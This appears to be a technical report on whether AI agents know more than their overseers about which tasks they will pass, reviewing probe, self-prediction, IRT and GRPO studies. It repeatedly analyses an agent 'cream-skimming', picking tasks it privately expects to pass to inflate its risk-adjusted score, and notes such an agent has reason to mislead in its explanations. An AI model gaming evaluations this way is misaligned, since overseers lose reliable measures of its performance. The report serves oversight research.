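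An overseer who could see both forecasts would still do better than with one. The forecasts agree on 76 questions and are right on 89% of them. They disagree on the other 24, where the agent succeeds half the time. Using both forecasts lowers the overseer's Brier score from 0.16 to 0.13, a knowledge gap of about 0.03. The agent could exploit this gap by picking the 12 questions that it expects to get right but the outside model expects it to fail. The overseer gives the agent a 20% chance of success on these questions, but the agent succeeds on half of them, for a risk-adjusted score of +0.30 per question.

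Ashuach and colleagues looked for this kind of private knowledge using probes, which are simple statistical models that predict something from a language model's internal numbers. They gave the same question to several models and recorded these numbers at the last word, before any model had answered. One probe used the target model's numbers to predict whether the target would answer correctly. Other probes made the same prediction from a different model's numbers. They trained all the probes on the target's actual results, so the probes differed only in which model's numbers they used.

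The main tests covered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. The researchers later added Qwen-3-32B to see whether a larger model behaved differently. They scored the probes first on all the questions, then only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on this smaller group, because a probe could then have learned to predict success whenever the outside model would fail.

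The table gives the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model. TriviaQA and HotpotQA contain factual questions, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Target model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, opposite results | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, opposite results | MATH, opposite results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
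| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On all the questions together, only Gemma's own probe had an advantage. Gemma's internal numbers were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two original models, so its advantage probably comes from representing the questions better in general, not from special knowledge of itself. On the factual questions where models had opposite results, every model's own probe was ahead, and all eight differences in the table are statistically significant. Results on Mintaka, the third set of factual questions, were weaker once the researchers included the 32-billion-parameter model. In maths, the models' own probes had no advantage.

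Ashuach and colleagues report a factual advantage of about 5%. This is the share of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score that the model's own probe closes, not a difference of five AUROC points. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a difference of 0.034 was 6.8% of that gap, so the gap must have been about 0.50. That puts the outside probe at chance and Gemma's own probe only slightly above it, at about 0.53, so neither was good at predicting whether Gemma would answer correctly.

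Scoring only these questions also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. The target has the opposite result from the outside model on every question, so any sign that the outside model will succeed favors the wrong prediction for the target. In the example above, the outside model's forecast would be wrong for all 20 such questions and the agent's would be right for 12. The test is therefore good evidence that models have some private knowledge about factual recall, but it exaggerates how much that knowledge improves forecasts. Comparing the probes on all the questions can instead make a real gap look like zero. An overseer would need to know how much combining both probes improves the forecast, which neither comparison measures.

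A plausible reason for the difference between factual recall and maths is that remembering a fact depends on what a model read in training and how well it retained it, which another model can only guess. The difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem itself. The researchers also found that the factual advantage was absent in the first layers of the network, appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through, and then grew, which fits the idea that it comes from looking something up in memory. The maths result is limited because the probes had access only to the question, and a model that starts working on a problem may learn something that an outsider can't see in the problem statement.

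Some private knowledge about recall may just be familiarity with a subject. When the researchers stripped the questions down to names and nouns, probes on the target model kept 54% to 75% of their predictive power above chance on the three factual sets. The probes kept 76% on MATH, where terms such as "eigenvalue" reveal the topic. They fell to chance on school maths word problems, because a topic such as savings accounts has little to do with how hard a problem is.

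An overseer with access to the agent's internal numbers could fit the same probe, as with the 2022 value head, so this signal needn't widen the knowledge gap.

### Predicting behaviour as well as success

*Strangers to Themselves* examined the broader question of whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than others can. It tested twelve models on nine evaluations, most of which measured habits rather than skill, such as how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed. Even when models could see the exact questions, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their actual behaviour. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was a better guide to a given model's behaviour, with a correlation of 0.35.

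That comparison is somewhat unfair, because averaging several predictions removes some of their errors. In a one-to-one comparison, a model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's. That difference of about 0.02 is too small to be good evidence of self-knowledge. Giving a model its own past results did not produce an advantage either. Given the same results, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the models' behaviour with a correlation of 0.28, against 0.19 for the models themselves.

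One of the nine evaluations did measure success, by recording how accurately each model answered questions in different MMLU subjects. Models' predictions of their own accuracy by subject had a correlation of 0.43 with the results, and the averaged predictions of other models reached 0.62. Simply taking the other models' average accuracy in each subject did better still, at 0.83. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates how much was left for a model to know about itself as

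1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation with the other models' average and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. For accuracy by subject this came to about 0.04. So about 96% of the reliable variation was common to the other models, and an overseer with their results already had it. But a subject's score averages over 20 questions, so a model could still have private knowledge about individual questions that cancels out in the average. The factual probes suggest that it does.

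Models' explanations of their decisions provide better evidence of self-knowledge. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. A second model then predicted what the first would decide in a similar case, with and without reading the explanation. Reading the explanation raised the accuracy of these predictions by 4 to 11 percentage points. To test whether it mattered which model wrote the explanation, the researchers replaced it with one by a model that had made the same decision but came from a different family.

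The original explanations worked better for all five families of models. With them, the second model corrected about 30% to 36% of the errors it made without an explanation, compared with 28% to 33% with the substitutes. The advantage ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. Since the second model was wrong about a third of the time without an explanation, this adds roughly one percentage point to its accuracy. Some of the advantage may come from models reading their own private reasoning before they write their explanations, although the Gemma models had an advantage without any private reasoning.

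This experiment was about what a model would decide, not whether it would be right. It also shows that an overseer can learn what an agent privately knows from the agent's own explanations, as long as the agent has no reason to mislead, but an agent that gains from choosing easy tasks does have a reason.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also found an own-model advantage, in models with no special training. On average, they estimated the distribution of their own answers better than other models could (p = 0.021). Even Qwen3-235B, which was much worse than the rest at describing itself, had this advantage. Two studies that did use training found no such advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and on claims about each other's, and each model's behaviour was as easy for the other model to predict as for the model itself.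 *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that a forecaster's general capability mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.

Similarity may explain some of the positive results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses earlier work in which models were better at predicting models similar to themselves. A model is more similar to itself than to any other, so it would predict itself best even without special access to its own workings. The paper still accepts that models predict themselves better, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned. On either explanation, a model closely related to the agent should predict it better than an unrelated model of equal ability, so an overseer can use this without settling the dispute.

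Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter test, under which a model has privileged access to its own state only if it can report that state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They applied the test to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Four models from OpenAI and Google each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models were no better at this than other models that saw the same sentence and instructions. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the setting was.

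*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) applies a similar standard to several tests that models had seemed to pass. A simple probe that used only the numerical representation of the input words did as well as the models' reports. So an outsider could have matched those reports without running the model's later layers.

An overseer with a copy of the agent can run it on a task many times and count the successes, which gives a better forecast than any model's opinion. This costs almost nothing for a trivia question, but for a software task that takes hours it may cost more than the work is worth. The agent can still judge such a task in a single short reply. Its private knowledge is therefore likely to matter most for cream-skimming on long tasks, which none of these studies tested.

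### What a model's own ratings add

*Beyond Confidence* comes closest to measuring what an agent's own forecast adds to an overseer's. Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks and rated their confidence, their ability and the effort required on a scale from 1 to 10. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model that was not among the twelve, separately rated how hard each question would be for a typical language model. The researchers then checked how well Opus's ratings predicted each model's success, and how much adding the model's own ratings improved the prediction.

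The table gives the increase in McFadden's pseudo-R² from adding one of the model's own ratings to a starting prediction. McFadden's pseudo-R² is the proportion by which a set of predictors reduces log loss, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, compared with giving every question the same probability. The starting prediction used only the length of the question in the first and third columns, and Claude's difficulty rating in the others.

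| Rating added | Standard tasks, beyond length | Standard tasks, beyond Claude's rating | Hard tasks, beyond length | Hard tasks, beyond Claude's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.097 | 0.008 | 0.095 | 0.009 |
| Ability | 0.065 | 0.008 | 0.078 | 0.011 |
| Confidence | 0.061 | 0.010 | 0.072 | 0.011 |

The models' ratings mostly contributed information about difficulty that Claude could also provide. This is clearest for effort, whose contribution fell by about nine tenths. The twelve models also ranked tasks similarly by effort, with an agreement score above 0.8, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with less than 0.6 for confidence. An agent's effort ratings may predict its success well, but another model can apparently give much the same ratings.

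An increase of 0.01 is small but not necessarily trivial. When success is about as likely as failure, the log loss with no predictors is 0.693, so an increase of 0.01 reduces it by about 0.007. Shifting forecasts by a typical amount d, in the right direction on average, reduces log loss by about 2d², so a reduction of 0.007 corresponds to d = 0.06. Knowing a model's own rating would therefore typically shift the overseer's forecast by about six percentage points. That corresponds to a knowledge gap of about 0.0035 in Brier score, compared with 0.09 in the first worked example, where the overseer knew only a task's category.

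This estimate could be too high for an agent choosing its tasks, because the models rated themselves after answering and may have noticed problems they could not have foreseen. Claude also had to judge difficulty for a typical model, without knowing which model would attempt the question or how it had performed in the past, both of which an overseer would normally know.

However, a whole number from 1 to 10 is a crude summary of what a model might know. The earlier experiments suggest that a model can learn to forecast its success much better by training on its own record. Xiao and colleagues found that such training could also help an outside forecaster, but none of these studies measured how much a well-trained agent would add to a well-trained outsider's forecasts. The small increase in *Beyond Confidence* is a reasonable estimate of what today's untrained self-ratings add, but a poor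 guide to the most an agent could know.

### Recall, reasoning and capability

The gap that remains is clearest in tasks that depend on whether a particular model remembers something. On maths problems there seems to be little or no gap, at least when both forecasters see only the problem. Most work that AI agents do requires both memory and reasoning. A coding agent may know a programming library unusually well from its training, while any capable model can follow the logic of the task. Ashuach and colleagues did not test coding, so it isn't known whether memory or reasoning matters more there.

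It is harder to say whether the gap grows with capability. In Xiao and colleagues' results, a model's advantage over an outside model in predicting its own failures from the question alone was slightly larger for the largest models. That is what we would expect if the gap grows, but the difference was within the noise. The outside model was also larger when the model it was forecasting was larger, so the comparison doesn't cover an agent that has become more capable than its overseer.

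Ashuach and colleagues tested this case with Qwen-3-32B as the target and outside probes from models less than a third of its size. On all the factual questions, the best outside probe was slightly better than Qwen-3-32B's own. On the factual questions where models had opposite results, its own probe had an average advantage of 0.012 across the three sets, compared with 0.015 to 0.027 for the smaller targets. The results therefore show no sign that the larger model had information about its own failures that the smaller models' probes lacked. This is the most direct evidence against a growing gap, but it comes from a single larger model answering short questions.

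Comparisons with frontier models are less precise. The one in *Strangers to Themselves* found no detectable effect of capability, but its 95% interval for the difference in correlation ran from −0.12 to +0.17. The frontier models' predictions also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became more useful with size among the Qwen 3 models but not among the proprietary ones. That trend is in the explanations' total usefulness, not in their advantage over another model's explanations.

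A convincing test would keep the overseer's model and records fixed while the agent became more capable, and measure how much the agent's forecast added at each level of capability. It would also use tasks long enough that the overseer could not easily run the agent to see whether it succeeds.

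## Estimating difficulty without asking the agent

An overseer who can't afford to run an agent on every task has to estimate difficulty some other way, usually from other agents' results or from the task itself. Researchers who do this mostly use item response theory (IRT), which comes from the design of exams. The simplest version gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β on the same scale. The agent's probability of success is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

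1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

The predicted chance of success is 50% when ability (θ) equals difficulty (β), and it approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. Researchers estimate θ and β by finding the values that best fit a record of which agents passed which tasks.

Suppose half of all tasks have a difficulty of −1 and half +1. The agent can tell which are which, but the overseer knows only the agent's average pass rate. The table shows what happens as the agent's ability rises from 0 to 3.

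| Agent's ability | Task difficulties | Passes easier tasks | Passes harder tasks | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 and +1 | 73% | 27% | 0.053 |
| 3 | −1 and +1 | 98% | 88% | 0.003 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 73% | 27% | 0.053 |

At ability 0, an agent that takes only the easier tasks beats its expected pass rate by 23 percentage points. At ability 3, it gains only 5 points because it passes nearly every task. Growing capability therefore reduces the advantage of choosing easier tasks if the tasks stay the same, but the advantage remains 23 points if the tasks get harder at the same pace.

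Tasks will probably get harder during training. *Agent psychometrics* recommends training on tasks whose success probability is neither too low nor too high, because an agent learns most from those. A developer who follows this advice keeps the agent in the range where choosing tasks is most advantageous.

How much an agent gains by taking only easier tasks also depends on how the overseer computes the score. If the overseer divided actual failures by expected failures, as New York does with deaths, an agent of ability 0 that did this would have a ratio of 0.54 (27% against 50%). At ability 3 the ratio would be 0.26 (1.8% against 6.9%), so the more capable agent would gain more.

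This version of IRT assumes that the same tasks are hard for every agent. If that were true, an overseer who knew the agent's ability and each task's difficulty would have nothing more to learn from the agent about difficulty. In practice, the overseer has to estimate the difficulty that agents share, and that estimate misses any difficulty specific to one agent.

### Predicting the difficulty of coding tasks

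*Agent psychometrics* tested how well an overseer can estimate the difficulty of coding tasks that no agent has tried. The researchers used four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, in which agents have to make software run faster. They fitted IRT difficulties to the known results, then fitted a linear formula to predict those difficulties from features drawn from each task's problem statement, code repository, tests and reference solution. Some features were a language model's ratings of the task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialised knowledge it needs. Others were embeddings, lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a text's content.

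The table shows the AUROC of forecasts for tasks left out of the fitting. The top row uses the agent's average success rate as the forecast for every task. The bottom row uses difficulties fitted to the actual results, including those for the left-out tasks, so it is a ceiling.

| Forecast based on | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
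| Ability and predicted difficulty | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Ability and fitted difficulty | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The predictor covered a little over half the distance between the top and bottom rows on SWE-bench Verified, and between 30% and 41% on the other benchmarks. It did worse on a benchmark it had never seen. After training on the other three, the best version scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, while forecasts that used only the underlying model's success rate scored 0.571 and 0.637.

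How much the reference solution helped depended on what else the overseer had. When the researchers removed it and kept everything else, AUROC fell by 0.046 on GSO, 0.012 on SWE-bench Verified and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. GSO is a special case because an agent passes only if its code reaches at least 95% of the speed of the expert's reference solution. When the predictor had only embeddings of the problem statement, adding the solution helped more, raising AUROC on SWE-bench Verified from 0.755 to 0.824.

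An overseer has no reference solution for a task that nobody has solved. The overseer may still have tests, and these results suggest that tests and the repository make up for much of the loss. But tests for an unsolved task are probably less reliable, since nobody has been able to run them against a correct solution.

Difficulty is much easier to estimate for tasks that other agents have already tried. For new combinations of a known model and a known scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), AUROC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench, close to the ceiling. The method can't handle a new model, but an overseer can estimate a new agent's ability from a small sample of tasks. In one test on SWE-bench Verified, three ways of choosing the sample gave similar estimates after about 40 tasks. The overseer's problem is therefore mainly judging new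 tasks, which are also what people will mostly want capable agents to do.

### Why a useless predictor can score well

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* covers 17 benchmarks in areas including coding, web browsing, mathematics, cybersecurity and office work, with results for 5,230 tasks and 497 agents. Its warning about AUROC applies even to a predictor that uses no information about the tasks.

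The success and the failure that AUROC compares may come from different agents. If agent a succeeded at task t and agent a′ failed at task t′, the forecasts are in the right order when

θ(a) − β(t) > θ(a′) − β(t′).

If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, the two β terms cancel and the condition becomes θ(a) > θ(a′). The forecast is then right whenever the success came from the better agent, as it usually does.

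An overseer who can't tell any two tasks apart can still get an AUROC of 0.80 when results from two agents are pooled. Suppose a strong agent passes 80% of tasks and a weak one 20%, and the overseer forecasts 80% for the strong agent and 20% for the weak one on every task. In 64% of success-failure pairs, the strong agent succeeded and the weak one failed, so the forecasts rank the pair correctly. In another 32%, both results come from the same agent, so the forecasts tie and the pair counts half. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

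In the real data, giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced 0.806, and the fitted difficulties reached 0.937. Part of each score in *Agent psychometrics* also comes from knowing the agents, but the top row of its results shows how much, so the improvement over that row comes from information about the tasks.

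The researchers therefore measured how well their predictor ordered tasks within a benchmark. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out some reasoning about each task, and smaller models then read this reasoning. At each word, the researchers calculated the reading model's entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Entropy is zero if the model is certain what comes next and rises as it becomes less sure. The full predictor combined the entropies of five models with their disagreements, embeddings and facts about the text and the benchmark. It needed about a twenty-fifth as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as running ten attempts at every task.

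The full predictor's ranking had a correlation of 0.399 with the fitted difficulties on familiar benchmarks (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match) and 0.225 on benchmarks left out of its training. The length of the task's text alone reached 0.086 and 0.101, respectively. If difficulties are roughly normally distributed, the full predictor accounts for about a sixth of their variation on familiar benchmarks and about a twentieth on new ones. In a second analysis, with slightly higher correlations, it correctly ordered 68% of pairs of tasks from the same benchmark on familiar benchmarks and 60% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Results on new benchmarks varied so much that the predictor was probably useless on some of them. But it had no reference solutions or repositories to work from, so an overseer of coding agents should be able to do better.

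Errors in predicted difficulty can also bias the overseer's forecast q. Suppose an agent has ability 0 and a task's predicted difficulty is +1, but its true difficulty is equally likely to be −1 or +3. Putting +1 into the formula gives q = 27%, but the agent's real chance of passing is the average of 73% and 5%, which is 39%. An agent could then gain 0.12 per task by taking tasks with high predicted difficulty, without knowing anything else about them. The overseer can correct this by checking how often agents passed earlier tasks with the same predicted difficulty.

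Some difficulty isn't visible in the task. The predictor rated one SWE-bench Verified problem as about average, but only 9% of attempts succeeded because the problem statement left out necessary information. It gave a similar rating to another problem that agents solved 72% of the time, which OpenAI discussed in an audit as a case of models having seen the answer in training. In the same audit, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them. A flawed test may surprise both the agent and its overseer, but an agent might know it has memorised an answer without its overseer knowing.

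A stronger model doesn't necessarily estimate difficulty better. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of sorting problems into easy, medium and hard. OpenAI's o4-mini, working from a few examples, sorted 41.6% correctly. A DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters sorted 66.3% correctly after training on the task. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of economics exam tasks without solving them, and the correlation between their ratings and their accuracy was only −0.185. They could identify the very hardest tasks but were poor at distinguishing difficulty among the rest.

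Models, like people, can misjudge a problem's difficulty from how it looks. In *MathDuels* (2026), models write problems for each other. One topology problem looks forbidding and needs advanced machinery, but 17 of 19 models solved it because the method is routine once recognised. The hard problems were often short counting questions whose structure was not obvious from the wording.

### How difficulty ratings age

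An overseer's difficulty ratings come from older agents or from people, and either kind may stop applying as agents improve. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, compared the two kinds by training probes to predict each problem's rating from the activations of 60 language models. Ratings for the American Mathematics Competitions problems were based on how many school students solved each one, while those for GSM8K were based on other language models' results.

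The best probe for the human ratings reached a rank correlation of 0.88, and the best probe for the model ratings reached 0.58. Probes on larger models matched the human ratings somewhat better, but model size made less difference for the model ratings.

The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with outcome-based reinforcement learning, and fitted new probes after every training step. The model's score on a separate maths test rose from 64.7% to as much as 76.2%. The probes for human ratings stayed as accurate or improved, but those for model ratings got worse by up to half across the network's early and middle layers. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that human ratings are a stable signal, while ratings derived from models stop fitting as models improve.

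That goes further than the experiment allows. The model ratings recorded what earlier language models had found hard, not what the trained model found hard. Their fading shows that those older results became harder to read from the trained model's internal numbers. It doesn't show that human ratings better predict which problems the trained model will fail, because the researchers didn't test this. The two kinds of rating also came from different problems, and school word problems may vary less in difficulty than competition problems. The main results come from one training run of one small model.

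A follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), fixes the largest of these problems. It compares human ratings with a model's own success rate on the same competition problems. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, has three settings for how much it reasons before answering. The table gives rank correlations.

| What the predictor used and predicted | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
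|---|---|---|---|
| Internal numbers, human difficulty | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Internal numbers, model's own success rate | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Words of the problem, model's own success rate | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

As the model reasoned more, human difficulty ratings remained just as easy to read from inside the model, but they became a worse guide to what it could do. Their correlation with the probe's estimate of difficulty for the model fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. At every setting, the probe for the model's own success predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. An overseer shouldn't prefer human ratings merely because they are easy to find inside the model.

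The bottom two rows bear on the knowledge gap because they compare predictions from a problem's words, which an overseer can always read, with predictions from the agent's internal numbers. Both predictions got worse with more reasoning, and by nearly the same amount, so the lead of the internal numbers stayed similar, at 0.16, 0.19 and 0.15. This shows no sign of a widening gap. The pattern was less clear on three other sets of maths problems, where the better of two probes led the word-based predictor by 0.11, 0.07 and 0.18 in AUROC. Picking the better probe afterwards inflates its lead, and the word-based predictor is far cruder than anything a serious overseer would use.

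Part of the decline probably comes from measuring success with only five attempts per problem. In the IRT example, an agent of ability 0 gets the same score out of five on the easier and harder tasks only about 7% of the time. At ability 3 this happens about half the time, usually because the agent passes both tasks on every attempt. The success rates then contain little information about difficulty that any predictor could match.

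If an overseer instead relies on ratings from a panel of models, it has to keep the panel up to date. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) points out that such ratings may change with the models in the panel. Agreement within the panel also doesn't prove that the ratings are right. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models were not reliably better at estimating what students find hard, but increasingly agreed with each other on wrong estimates. This might not be a problem for an overseer of AI agents if the agents share the panel's view of what is hard.

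### Human solving times and expert ratings

Human difficulty still predicts AI success to some extent. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) studied 50 problems from a website where people solve mathematical puzzles by programming. It measured difficulty by the average time of the five fastest people and compared this with the results of 25 AI model configurations. Models failed more often on problems that took people longer, roughly as if they had a fixed chance of going wrong in each hour's worth of human work. A model that solves 80% of one-hour problems would then solve 64% of two-hour problems and 51% of three-hour ones. For the typical configuration, this curve accounted for 92% of the variation between groups of problems. But grouping averages out the differences between individual problems, and an agent choosing tasks would exploit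 those differences.

Models' success rate on problems that take people a given time also changes quickly. By April 2026 the strongest models solved half of the problems that take the fastest people about 2.5 to 4.3 hours, and this time had been doubling roughly every 75 days. If that pace continued, it would grow nearly thirtyfold in a year. An overseer could keep the same ordering of tasks but would have to re-estimate the pass rates every few weeks. In Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt doubts that solving time is a good way to think about difficulty.

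The ordering is weaker for some kinds of work and some models. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and small language models on deliberately confusing code. The reasoning models tended to fail where people failed, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, but the models without reasoning training showed almost no relationship. *The Shared Word* (2026) used Dutch word puzzles. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 47% of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were right and 18% of those for which all three were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles in the second group, so human failure on a puzzle is a much weaker sign that a frontier model will fail too.

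Research mathematics is a harder test, because experts often have to judge the difficulty of problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, had chosen them from 652 open problems as the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting. With one attempt and $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

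This low rate fits the idea that experts can recognise hard problems, but the researchers did not run the same models on problems that Bloom had passed over. Earlier evidence suggests that those problems would have been easier. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in January 2026 had a success rate of 1% to 2%, with the successes clustered among easier problems. Bloom also thinks many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and had straightforward solutions, though three were famous.

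Bloom's judgement gave little indication of which of the 68 conjectures the model would settle. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled five in all. It disproved one in all six attempts and proved another in all four. It also disproved a conjecture from 1931, probably the oldest open problem Erdős posed, in two of four attempts. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without settling any. So a single expert category, "hardest and most interesting", contained problems that the model solved every time and many that it apparently could not solve at all. An agent that could tell them apart in advance would know much more about their difficulty than an overseer who relied on the category.

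A proper test needs difficulty ratings made before anyone knows the results, since experts may think less of a problem once AI has solved it. The research organisation Epoch AI runs a set of open problems for AI. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that several models had solved one of them, about hypergraphs, by March 2026. Epoch AI removed it in July because it was, in hindsight, not notable enough, according to its *Open problems*. Experts can also revise their judgements of difficulty. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a mathematician who contributed to the project warns that the field has often misjudged how hard a problem was until someone found a simple proof.

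*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) comes closer to the right design. Mathematicians supplied ten problems they had solved but not published, and recorded an estimate of each one's difficulty before the test. AI systems earned at least one passing grade on seven of them. With only ten problems, however, the test could detect only a very strong relationship between estimated difficulty and AI success.

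The largest set of results can't settle the question either. In October 2026, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems. It did not say which problems the model had failed (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 90 of the solved problems among a "top 500", but AI models produced that ranking, and it isn't a rating of difficulty. If OpenAI published the failures, experts who had not seen the results could rate the difficulty of a sample of all 4,000 problems, which would be a much better test than any so far.

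### How much an overseer can recover

These results allow a rough comparison between overseers and agents. The raw and standardised difficulties of the two SWE-bench Verified problems mentioned above imply a standard deviation of about 2.5 on the IRT scale for that benchmark. Assuming a normal distribution and an agent that passes half the tasks, a predictor with a correlation of 0.399 would have an AUROC of about 0.65, and one with a correlation of 0.225 would have about 0.59. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted their own success on SWE-bench Pro with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64 before starting work. So an overseer with records from similar tasks and a predictor that takes little compute may already rank tasks about as well as today's agents do. The agent would still have some advantage if it knew different things from the overseer.

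*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) shows that a formula can estimate the length of a task well and still not capture what makes it hard for a particular agent. The paper uses puzzles in which a planner must find a sequence of actions, such as stacking blocks in a given order. A decades-old formula estimates the work remaining while ignoring the harmful side effects of each action. Its ranking of the puzzles had an average correlation of 0.931 with their ranking by shortest solution length. The researchers then replaced the meaningful names in the block puzzles with arbitrary ones. This did not change the structure of the puzzles or the formula's estimates, but a language model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40.0%.

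The overseer could learn about this weakness from the agent's past results on similar puzzles, or from its internal numbers. In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to read the internal numbers of two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models after the models had read a question. On two sets of general and science questions, the network predicted whether each model would answer correctly in all three attempts, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94. Difficulty ratings from a separate language model scored between 0.38 and 0.44, slightly worse than chance. The comparison favors the network, because it had trained on the models' own results and the outside rater had not. Still, it suggests that a developer who owns the agent can learn far more about what the agent will find difficult than a customer who sees only the task and the agent's output.

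An overseer can estimate difficulty well when other agents have tried the same tasks, and moderately well for new tasks of a familiar kind. It estimates poorly for new kinds of work, where it has no records to learn from. It also misses how the agent's own training affects difficulty, such as through a memorised answer or an unfamiliar vocabulary, unless it has the agent's past results or access to its internals.

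## Training on assigned tasks with repeated attempts

During training, an overseer can let the agent attempt a task several times and see how often it succeeds, so the overseer doesn't have to predict how hard the task is. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of outcome-based training, works this way. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes methods of this kind as the default for reinforcement learning on language models.

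The adjustment for difficulty was a by-product of an effort to save memory and computing power. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the agent, to predict how much reward the agent will get, which is much like predicting difficulty. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaced that network with the average result of repeated attempts.

For each task, the agent makes a group of attempts, with some randomness so that they differ. A checker gives each attempt a reward R, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO then turns the reward into a score:

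score = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If the agent passes a task in 7 of 8 attempts, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so each success scores 0.125/0.331 = 0.38. If it passes in only 1 of 8, the standard deviation is the same but the mean is 0.125, so the success scores 0.875/0.331 = 2.65.

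| Passes in eight attempts | Group mean | Standard deviation | Score for a success | Score for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

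### Why easy tasks stop paying

Before the division, this is the risk-adjusted score from the start of the report, the outcome minus q, where q is the agent's own pass rate on the task. The scores in a group always add up to zero, so the agent's average score is no higher on an easy task than on a hard one. On the task the agent passed 7 times in 8, for example, seven successes at 0.38 cancel one failure at −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an attempt's score depends entirely on how it compares with other attempts at the same prompt.

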